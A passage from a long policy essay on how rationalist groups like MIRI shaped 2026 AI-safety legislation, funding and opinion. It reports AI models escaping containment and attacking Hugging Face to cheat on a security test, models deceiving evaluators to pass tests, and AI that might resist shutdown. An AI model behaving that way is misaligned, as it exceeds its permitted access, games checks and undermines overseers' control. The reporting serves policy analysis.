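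or about five years. With 1,600 chips it would need less than three weeks. MIRI's team has also written about how countries could check on one another. It wants them to be able to track where chips are, make sure that nobody is using them for large-scale training, and evaluate what AI models can do.

Progress in algorithms is harder to control. If researchers tripled the efficiency of training every year, after two years 10²⁴ operations would produce a system that takes 9 × 10²⁴ today. The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This may be its most intrusive provision, because it is harder for an inspector to find out what a mathematician is working on than to count chips. Members could respond to violations with measures up to and including force, as Yudkowsky had proposed in TIME.

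### How the bill and the treaty compare

| | MIRI's draft treaty | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | A coalition led by the United States and China | The United States, which would then seek agreements abroad |
| Computing power | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring above 10²² | Pause at 10²⁵ operations or more |
| How long | Until superintelligence can be safe | Pause until a department has staff and rules; permanent ban on superintelligence |
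| Research | Ban on dangerous research, including work on more efficient training | No similar ban announced |
| Monitoring | Chip tracking and international verification | Development plans, charters and approval before release |
| Penalties | Pressure on countries, up to force | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |

In practice, MIRI's proposal and the bill differ most after the pause. MIRI would keep the limit on computing power, because its staff doubt that anyone can predict a system's abilities before training it and think that finding out afterwards may be too late. Under the bill, companies could resume large training runs once the department had approved their plans. Officials would then have to recognize a superintelligence from those plans or catch its early signs in tests. One of those signs is the ability to deceive people, which might let a system pass the tests.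 Someone who thinks alignment is easier than MIRI does could reasonably prefer the bill, since it would let useful work continue under supervision.

The bill also differs from MIRI's treaty in that it would stop American companies first and then send diplomats to negotiate, while the treaty would bind the United States and China together. Casar told reporters that people in the tech industry and elsewhere had objected to a compulsory pause at home without an agreement abroad. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that Sanders, too, thought avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require a deal with China, and that he compared it to the arms control treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

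The bill goes further than MIRI in one respect, because Sanders and Casar want the ban to be permanent. MIRI hopes humanity will build superintelligence one day, after it has learned how.

No sponsor or drafter of the bill is known to have credited MIRI with any part of it, and its details suggest other sources. The 10²⁵ threshold is ten times MIRI's limit and matches the one the European Union's AI Act uses to identify general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk. A 2025 Senate bill on evaluating AI used 10²⁶. The sponsors announced neither of MIRI's most distinctive ideas, a ban on certain research and a very low limit on unmonitored chips. Sanders shares MIRI's general aim of banning superintelligence everywhere, but by 2026 the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI were asking for that too. Any similarity between the bill's text and MIRI's proposals could therefore be explained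 equally well by the influence of other groups.

Some of the bill's supporters sound more like MIRI than the sponsors do. Several current employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity." Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, was less sure of the outcome but said that people "shouldn't be playing such games." It is unclear from their statements who convinced them.

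### The campaigns in Britain and Canada

In Britain it is much clearer who wrote the bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the campaign group ControlAI drafted it. On its website, ControlAI invites parliamentarians to introduce its bill, gives the public a tool for writing to their representatives, and organizes local chapters.

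The bill would forbid the development of AI that could seriously damage national security by bypassing or disabling the human authorities responsible for it. It would also monitor and restrict steps toward such AI, and create new offences punishable by large fines or prison. It would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Like MIRI, ControlAI wants to stop dangerous systems before anyone completes them, and wants other countries to join the effort.

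Sobel made some of the rationalists' points in Parliament. He said nobody knew how to keep superintelligent AI under human control, and that it might copy itself and resist being shut down. But he presented this mainly as a threat to British sovereignty, "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He told his colleagues they needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

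Yudkowsky's allies also have other priorities. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading ControlAI's campaign, which the historian Yuval Noah Harari had endorsed. Berger complained that Britain depended completely on American and Chinese models and was being left behind in AI development. This is an argument for more research and development in Britain, which is almost the opposite of MIRI's complaint. Berger's support is therefore not a sign that she accepts Yudkowsky's argument.

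Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which a member introduces independently of the government. Such bills seldom become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support. ControlAI did influence a legislator, since Sobel introduced a text that the group had written. But ControlAI is better treated as an ally of the rationalist voices than as one of them, so those voices should not get credit for its influence on Sobel.

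ControlAI says it is also working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. Canadian lawmakers have joined the campaign, but it has not committed Canada to anything so far.

### What has been adopted

The American government has acted mostly through voluntary agreement. On September 29, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

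The Accord commits the companies to have people check their work by set dates, but it does not require them to train smaller models or wait before training larger ones. Because it is voluntary, a company that broke its word would face embarrassment more than punishment, and Sanders had just accused three of the six of ignoring similar promises. Audits could still help a future government stop a dangerous project by alerting officials to it. MIRI would count that as progress towards the "off switch" it wants governments to build.

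The Accord's name has caused confusion. Trump had told the United Nations that he would say "super intelligence" because "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and he directed federal agencies to do the same in an executive order of September 29. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI. But anyone who adopts the administration's usage will take a proposal to ban superintelligence to mean a ban on all AI.

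Congress has passed nothing comparable to a halt either. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in what they would require before a model causes alarm.

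Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the furthest from a halt. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so companies could keep building larger systems unless the government blocked a particular one.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model. Officials could block a release, but that would not by itself prevent dangers that arise earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares fear a superintelligence that escapes during training or while its makers are using it privately, and in AI 2027 the most dangerous systems operate inside the company.

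The SAFE AI Act comes closest to banning superintelligence. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a superintelligent system early. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and the government could limit how fast AI capabilities grow. It could use that power to slow the industry a great deal, but the act would not require it to stop capabilities from growing altogether.

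Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed it in early December 2026, they would not have taken effect until June 2028. In 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had moved their forecasts to later dates, but in their November 2026 update they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. If that update is right, the evaluators would start too late, though on Ege Erdil's slower forecast they would probably have years to spare.

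None of the three proposals would apply outside the United States. A halt needs other countries to take part, above all China, and the US and Chinese governments have only begun to talk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported the start of a US–China dialogue on AI in late September, the week after Xi's visit to Washington. Days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won the race would win everything.

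Binding rules exist elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act regulates the most powerful general-purpose models, and a California law calls for independent oversight of AI companies, which Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to implement sooner. Both laws regulate companies that develop frontier AI but allow them to keep developing it.

### The chances of passage

The Sanders–Casar bill has very little chance in this Congress. Republicans control both chambers, Trump opposes much milder rules, and Cappelletti reports that lawmakers have struggled to agree even on those. Some people who share the sponsors' worry also have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

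The other proposals are more likely to pass, but their chances are still poor. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft and has only one Republican backer, though the Sanders–Casar bill had none when its sponsors announced it. The Accord may also make all three harder to pass, since opponents can now argue that Congress should wait for the results of the audits the companies have already agreed to.

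Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Sanders and Casar seem to be planning beyond that date. Wu found that progressives wanted Democrats who may run for president in 2028 to prioritize the ban, and a candidate who adopted it would have to defend it in public for more than a year.

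## What moved Washington in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within two days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Coxon clearly set off this surge, but it is less clear why he succeeded when more senior people had failed with much the same warning. The summer's AI incidents and two decades of rationalist writing may each have prepared Washington to listen.

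### Seven weeks from incident to alarm

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI says one of its models was behind a breach at another AI company |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports three incidents involving its own models |
| August 4 | Britain's AI Security Institute reports another |
| September 3 | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns, and a senior Anthropic researcher backs him within hours |
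| September 13–14 | Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump reject calls for new rules |
| September 29 | Trump signs a voluntary accord with six companies |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported the first disclosure, that OpenAI's models had escaped the system meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models reached real computer systems because an outside evaluator had misconfigured a test environment. In the British case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. In all four later incidents, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do.

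People inside the companies were speaking up before Coxon quit. In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. By the end of September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all said the industry should slow down. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspected that money explained these statements better than safety did, since Anthropic and OpenAI were spending their investors' money very quickly.

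That is hard to say of Coxon, who left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He was also an unusual critic because he had never worked on safety. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (Booth, 2026) reports that he left because he had concluded that progress was speeding up and nobody had it under control, not because of any single discovery. As evidence that progress was speeding up, he cited AI's recent results in mathematics. OpenAI had just announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. The Hugging Face attack had also made it seem plausible to him that AI could escape human control.

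Hours later Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. His colleagues Samuel Marks and Joe Benton also backed Coxon's account.

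### Whom the lawmakers cited

If campaigners had persuaded members of Congress, some members might have mentioned them. Three news articles from that week provide a small sample of what members said: Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026), Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), and Lichtenberg's article. Together they quote more than two words from each of ten members, one of them anonymous.

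None of the ten named MIRI, the AI Futures Project, a scientist or any of the summer's incidents. One mentioned Coxon, but only to say "I think he's wrong". Another, Representative Greg Landsman of Ohio, said everyone wanted regulation, "including the industry". The other eight gave no source for their concern.

This is weak evidence against the campaigners. The members were just as silent about the incidents, which almost every observer thinks mattered. Reporters also cut statements down to one sentence, usually about what the member wants to do. Even if one in ten such quotations named a campaigner, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time. But the count does make it unlikely that members routinely credited the campaigners.

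Longer statements cite insiders and incidents. Sanders had cited both when he announced his bill. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told a rally that "we were warned again" of a risk to the human species, which must refer to Coxon. Reporters gave the same two explanations with different emphasis. Gold wrote that the resignation had "jolted awake" some lawmakers, while *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) put more weight on the fear that developers were losing control of their models.

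Members' proposals are more revealing than their citations. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to make developers build a "kill switch" into their systems. Senator Michael Bennet revived his plan for an agency to regulate large technology companies, and Sanders repeated that he would soon introduce his ban. Coxon had not suggested any legislation, but he gave these members an audience, which they used to promote ideas they already had. Campaigners could therefore have influenced some members' proposals without influencing their timing.

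### Why earlier warnings failed

Gioino (2026), in *After a decade of failed bills and three years of resignations*, counts at least four insiders who had warned the public before Coxon, none of whom got a bill through Congress. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who worked on safety there, left in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, saying that "the world is in peril". Leike's resignation post had 6.1 million views and Sharma's about one million, compared with more than 170 million for Coxon's.

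Sharma's case is the hardest to explain on the influence view. By February 2026, the TIME article was almost three years old, and AI 2027 and the book had been out for months. Yudkowsky and Soares briefed Sanders at around the same time. If three years of campaigning had made Washington receptive, Congress should have reacted at least a little when a safety researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about the whole world.

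Much changed in the following seven months. Forlini argues in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack gave people a tangible example of an AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. The industry was also losing political support for other reasons. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed data centres, moved to pause or restrict them.

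But the incidents did not produce the surge by themselves either. Exactly seven weeks passed between OpenAI's first disclosure and Coxon's resignation. Congress was away for part of that time, which may explain some of the delay, but dozens of members posted on X in September before returning to Washington. In August, they seem to have lacked someone to tell them what the incidents meant.

Coxon was well suited to do that, though he had little new to tell them. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* described his message as "not-at-all breaking news". The journalist Ian Krietzberg pointed out that he had revealed no non-public information about either company, and Forlini wanted documents, examples and a proposal that officials could act on. If these critics are right, Congress was reacting to an old claim from someone who had helped build the technology and had given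 up money to say so.

Gioino thinks the decisive difference was Hubinger. When earlier insiders resigned, their former employers could treat them as disappointed former staff. Hubinger still led alignment research at the company Coxon had accused, and he publicly agreed with Coxon the same evening. This seems right, but nobody can tell whether his reply made the story spread or whether it was already spreading.

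### What came from the rationalist community

Hubinger is also the best evidence for the influence of rationalist ideas. Before he joined Anthropic, he was a research fellow at MIRI. *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on which he was lead author, describes how training might produce a system with its own goals, which might behave well during training because it expects to pursue those goals later. His early work on AI risk belongs to the rationalist community, so he counts as a rationalist-origin voice, although the public met him as an Anthropic employee. If his support made the difference in September, the insider and rationalist explanations overlap.

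But that does not support the case for a *return* to influence. Hubinger learned his trade at MIRI when it was a research institute with little interest in politics. The TIME article, the book and AI 2027 came later, and his beliefs can be explained without them. MIRI's technical work, which its own leaders considered largely a failure, may have done more for its cause in September 2026 than the campaign that replaced it.

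Coxon's background is less certain. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026), he came across Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and then studied mathematics at Cambridge. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, a long-standing opponent of the community's views, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) that Coxon was never an ordinary programmer who became alarmed. Goertzel says that in 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London college for people who want to change politics through technology, and that the college had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. He adds that Good Ventures, the foundation of two of effective altruism's biggest donors, gave Coxon a $20,159 scholarship in 2022, but admits that the exact figure is now "online gossip".

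If these details are correct, Coxon knew the argument about superintelligence long before he worked on large models, and newspapers that presented him as a technician alarmed by his own work left out something relevant. The details do not show that effective altruists planned his resignation, as Goertzel suspects. A former colleague, Will DePue, called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers did. The details also do not make him a rationalist, since effective altruism and Bostrom's book both reached many people who never read LessWrong.

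Coxon's only documented link to a rationalist-origin group is to the AI Futures Project, which he told TIME had inspired him. He said he hoped to do similar work, showing people what the future might look like, but did not say that AI 2027 had persuaded him to quit. When the journalist Taylor Lorenz dismissed his post as "doomer" talk, he replied that people need only read what the companies' own chief executives had said. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

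The vocabulary is harder to trace to any one person. Coxon accused the companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", and Hubinger estimated the chance that everyone would die. Rationalists had discussed AI in these terms since the 2000s, and they did much to make such estimates normal among people who work on AI. Some legislators were using this language well before September. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a House hearing on competition with China at which Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said that nobody should release an AI, American or Chinese, until "we know it's safe". He was working on a bill requiring advanced AI to be aligned with human values. But by 2026, a legislator could have learned these words from Hinton, Bostrom or Altman.

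Many members had also not taken up the rationalists' argument. Gold's sources thought only one bill had a real chance of passing before 2027, and it came from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune. Cruz said it would deal with catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Those words suggest a worry about people using AI to make weapons, which is a different problem from an AI that takes over by itself.

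The groundwork may have mattered most in how people understood the incidents. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had as much reason as anyone to be alarmed by the attack on his company, but he praised OpenAI for its help with the investigation and concluded that everyone defending computer systems needed broad access to AI. OpenAI likewise argued that models good at hacking could help security teams. Both conclusions are defensible, and both weigh against a halt. A legislator who took the same attack as a sign that AI was escaping human control had to get that interpretation elsewhere. Coxon offered it in September, and Yudkowsky had been offering it for about twenty years.

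### Why the dates cannot settle it

Sanders wanted a treaty before the incidents and announced his bill before Coxon resigned. Congress was also working on AI safety before either event. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported on a 269-page draft that a bipartisan House group released days after Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. In early August, a commentary in Fortune (2026) said Washington was getting closer "every day" to a federal framework.

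Beyond that, the dates are little help, because too many things happened at once. Within about seven weeks there were several attacks by AI agents, a letter from more than a thousand employees, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, a proposed ban and a viral resignation, with an election two months away. Washington reacted only once, so the timing can't show how much each of these six or seven causes contributed.

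The causes may not be separable. Perhaps members of Congress would have ignored Coxon without the Hugging Face attack, and would have shrugged off the attack if nobody like Coxon had interpreted it. Perhaps he would also never have thought of quitting without the ideas he first met in Bostrom's book. If so, removing any one of the three would have prevented the surge, and the question of whether events or campaigners caused it has no answer.

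Better evidence would come from congressional offices. Interviewers could ask staff what they had read about superintelligence before September 8 and whom they called on September 9. Dated drafts of bills would be more reliable than memories, particularly if they showed that a passage came from a campaigner's or company's email. Any such study would need to include AI companies, which, like advocacy groups, were already sending Senate staff comments on the Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft in early September. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the "AI policy window is open, for now. We intend to use it."

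Researchers could also compare offices that campaigners had briefed with offices they had not. But members who accept a briefing are probably interested already. To account for this, researchers could look only at members who had agreed to a meeting, and compare those who met campaigners in August with those still waiting on September 8. The two groups should have been about equally interested beforehand. If those briefed in August were much quicker to call for a ban, the briefings probably helped.

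Other countries provide a rougher test of whether campaigning was necessary. In Britain, a former Treasury minister responded to Coxon by calling for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on "out-of-control" models. But ControlAI had been lobbying Parliament, so the British case doesn't show what happens without a campaign. A better test would be a country whose politicians followed the same news but had hardly met a campaigner. If they also started talking about superintelligence, campaigning was probably not necessary, but if they talked only about hacking and electricity prices, the campaigners' earlier work would look more important. This comparison would still be imperfect, because anyone can read AI 2027 online and politicians copy their American counterparts.

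### How far the surge went

The surge changed what many Democrats said but had little immediate effect on the people who controlled the government. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the election. Democrats demanded that Speaker Johnson cancel the recess, but he told CNN that action by Congress would hand the AI race to China. He planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres instead. Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", but he also said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American.

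On September 14 Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Kahn (2026) reports in *Push for AI regulation mounts* that he also lashed out at Anthropic. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord. The alarm may have pushed him to sign, and if so, the accord was the surge's most concrete result. But his administration had been acting on AI safety before the incidents became public, and voluntary promises fit his earlier policy, so he might have sought them anyway.

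Democrats mostly talked about plans for 2027. Barack Obama told donors that AI regulation should be central to the party's agenda if it won the House, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI with members from both parties. But according to Tharp, few Senate candidates in battleground states had spoken up about AI by September 14; besides Ossoff, they included Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and Angie Nixon in Florida.

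Some Democrats were not persuaded even in private. The anonymous member who thought Coxon was wrong, the senior Democrat on a House committee, told Solender that people who arrive with extreme predictions usually undermine "their credibility". The member still supported a select committee, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI. By late October, officials were also impatient with the companies. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that officials had come to see AI industry leaders as a political liability and wished they would stop talking.

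## Standing and funding among AI safety professionals

The rationalist community once largely decided what people in AI safety worked on, so this is the one field where it had real influence to regain. By the end of 2026, MIRI was richer than it had been for years, and many AI safety professionals had come to want a slowdown. But donors were funding MIRI to campaign rather than to lead research, and the professionals who moved towards its policy mostly cited evidence from other sources.

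### Who pays for MIRI's campaign

MIRI relied for years on large gifts it had received in 2020 and 2021. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years. It had spent about $7.1 million that year and expected to spend about $8 million in 2026. It wanted two years of expenses in reserve and had $10 million, so it asked for another $6 million. Its earlier donors had mostly funded alignment research, and MIRI said it did not know how many would also fund communications and policy work.

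MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a regular supporter of work on AI risk, added $1.6 million in matching money. The total of $3.4 million was only 57% of the target, but it was the most MIRI had ever raised in a fundraiser. The 195 new donors gave 38% of the direct donations, or roughly $680,000. This is the money most plausibly attributable to the book and the interviews, though some of the new donors may have been reading LessWrong for years.

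Two donors then improved MIRI's finances far more than the other 350 did. In January 2026 an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser, and shortly afterwards Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, about 60% of the $16.3 million MIRI received that winter. MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled.

Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, is the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety, according to a New York Times article quoted at length in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). He and his wife, Cari Tuna, do most of this giving through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation was also MIRI's most important supporter for years. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists $15.9 million in total from the foundation, nearly three times as much as from the second-largest contributor, the cryptocurrency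 founder Vitalik Buterin.

That support dates from MIRI's research years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a grant of $2.65 million over two years, and in 2020 the foundation supplied about two-thirds of MIRI's income. It is not known to have made MIRI a new grant since then, including after MIRI began to campaign.

The new gift was probably personal. MIRI thanks "Dustin" and does not mention the foundation, though it does not say how he paid. This matters for MIRI's standing because a personal gift shows only his own view. In 2019 a committee looked into the grant, so that money reflected the judgement of several people whose job was to compare MIRI with other groups. Dustin's support is unusually important because his fortune pays for much of the field, but it does not show that the foundation's staff would have chosen MIRI.

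His public statements suggest why he gave. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, he told the New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that "everyone else on the frontier" should slow down along with Anthropic. He and Tuna had moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from selling them. The slowdown he called for is well short of MIRI's treaty, and he may have come to think AI was moving too fast by watching Anthropic as a board observer.

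Groups that do technical research can raise much more. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems are robust and whether they deceive people, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its backers include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and a fund supported by the AI companies' industry body. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. These sums may cover several years, so they can't be compared directly with MIRI's annual budget. Even so, Redwood's grant is more than twice what MIRI raised in its best winter, which included a gift it can't count on receiving again.

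MIRI's projected spending for 2026 is close to the $7.7 million it spent in 2020, when its team was at its largest. The field has grown since then.

MIRI may benefit less from the next wave of donations. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, a projection that depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Anthropic has now done so, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. People who got rich building frontier AI may be glad to fund research that makes it safer, but fewer would probably fund a campaign to shut it down, though Moskovitz, an Anthropic investor, has done so.

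### A lobby group that ran out of money

The Center for AI Policy, by contrast, closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. Thomas Larsen founded it after doing research at MIRI, so it counts as a rationalist-origin group. It asked Congress for strong legislation, including licences for advanced AI, independent audits and emergency powers. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff and eight briefings that reached more than 150 staffers.

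This was almost exactly the work that the sympathetic reader of AI 2027 had said still needed doing. According to a former employee, congressional offices accepted the group's edits to three draft bills, one of which gave a safety office more power. Three sponsors quoted its endorsement in their press releases. But the employee concedes that nobody really knows how much difference the group made.

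Several people who knew the funders blamed the group's closure on its own mistakes. It had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, its staff disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The former employee had started writing an account of the closure believing it proved that AI safety donors do not want direct advocacy, but gave up that belief after these and similar conversations. Nobody told the employee that the group had done more harm than good.

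The funders also held advocacy to a high standard. They worried that a clumsy lobbyist could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that would be hard to undo, whereas a bad research project usually just wastes money. By the employee's estimate, less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, and AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate. These figures come from an advocate, but they would have to be greatly exaggerated for there to be no imbalance.

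Under American tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a charity like MIRI but not to a group set up mainly to lobby, and many foundations cannot give to such a group at all. MIRI can therefore accept money that the Center for AI Policy could not. This is one reason the two don't offer a fair comparison of public campaigning with lobbying.

The timing suggests that the book may have made donors more willing to back people who talk openly about extinction. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money before the book came out, and MIRI received its two large gifts within five months of publication. But Moskovitz is only one donor, and the Center ran out of money even though the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported it more than once. Stronger evidence of a change would be a new lobby group that asks for equally strong laws, has no famous authors, and still finds steady funding.

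### What professionals made of the book

Some safety organizations helped promote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, made a web page for the book's readers. The page, *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, lists the book first among the key books on the subject, ahead of the center's own textbook, and calls it a "distillation of decades of research". AI Frontiers published its *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) the day the book came out, and 80,000 Hours made a video for the book.

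Like the book's endorsements, this help does not prove agreement with the book's conclusion. The Center for AI Safety's page also invites readers to sign up for the center's newsletter, so the center could gain subscribers whether or not its staff agreed.

Most of those who gave numbers rejected the book's near-certainty of disaster. Alexander and Greenblatt both put the risk below 50%, and even Hubinger, who once worked at MIRI, said only that extinction within a decade was more than 10% likely. Most people would find any of these figures appalling, but a researcher who thinks there is a good chance of survival has much more reason to keep working on alignment than one who accepts the book's view.

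Alexander describes this difference from a funder's point of view in his Astral Codex Ten review. While giving out grants for AI work, he asked MIRI why he should choose it over groups with more talent or a more famous spokesman. He says the answer was "moral clarity", and that by comparison most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused. Moral clarity is a better reason to fund a campaign than to let someone choose your research projects.

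Prospective donors had doubts too. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the fundraiser, MIRI said it planned to try things unlike anything it had done before, which made its record, apart from the book, a poor guide. One critic there quoted at length from Collier's hostile review. So some of these readers thought poorly of the book, the one success MIRI could point to.

### How opinion moved in 2026

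The clearest sign of a change was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement in which employees of frontier AI companies asked for tools to pace AI development. Its 1,386 signatories included chief scientists, founders and people who lead safety work, such as Anca Dragan at Google, Summer Yue at Meta, and Jan Leike and Chris Olah at Anthropic. The statement said that the world might need "the option to buy time".

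Such tools are close to the "off switch" MIRI had been asking for since January 2024, because neither the tools nor the switch would commit governments to slowing down now. Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the competition a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said people had to coordinate to survive.

The signatories' stated reason was that companies might soon automate AI research. AI 2027 had made that idea vivid, but many signatories knew it firsthand because they were doing the automating. They also wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better. A person could sign without thinking that alignment was hopeless or that Yudkowsky had been right.

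By early November, people in and around the field were arguing more about how to pause than about whether to. Alexander had criticized campaigners who told companies to "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supported a global pause but objected to making unilateral gestures the main strategy. Mowshowitz replied that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should normally stop.

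The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed that one company stop its capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if nobody followed. A company could define such a pause to fit its own teams, which would be much easier than agreeing on a definition with its rivals. This argument took place on LessWrong and rationalist blogs, so some professionals still use the community's sites to debate. But Alexander, one of the community's best-known writers, was on the more cautious side.

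Events then moved more people towards supporting a pause. On November 5, METR published its report on how fast Anthropic was progressing. Eight days later, Jurkovic (2026) argued in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that most people in AI safety without technical jobs were working on plans that would produce results too late. Jurkovic said they should spend the next six to twelve months pressing the companies or the state of California for a pause or an aggressive slowdown, and that lobbying in Washington would make sense if there were an incident about ten times as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

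Jurkovic's advice would turn a large part of the profession into campaigners, a change MIRI made in 2023. But the advice rests on METR's measurements and on a guess that superintelligence could arrive by early 2028. Mowshowitz complains that people should not have waited for METR, and his complaint is fairly good evidence about influence. If a report by three people from METR moved professionals more than years of warnings did, the warnings had not been enough.

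Concern had also spread beyond safety specialists. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop frontier development. That figure combines support for slowing with support for stopping, but someone who wants companies to take an extra year over each model might not support a ban lasting decades.

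### Christiano's call for a pause

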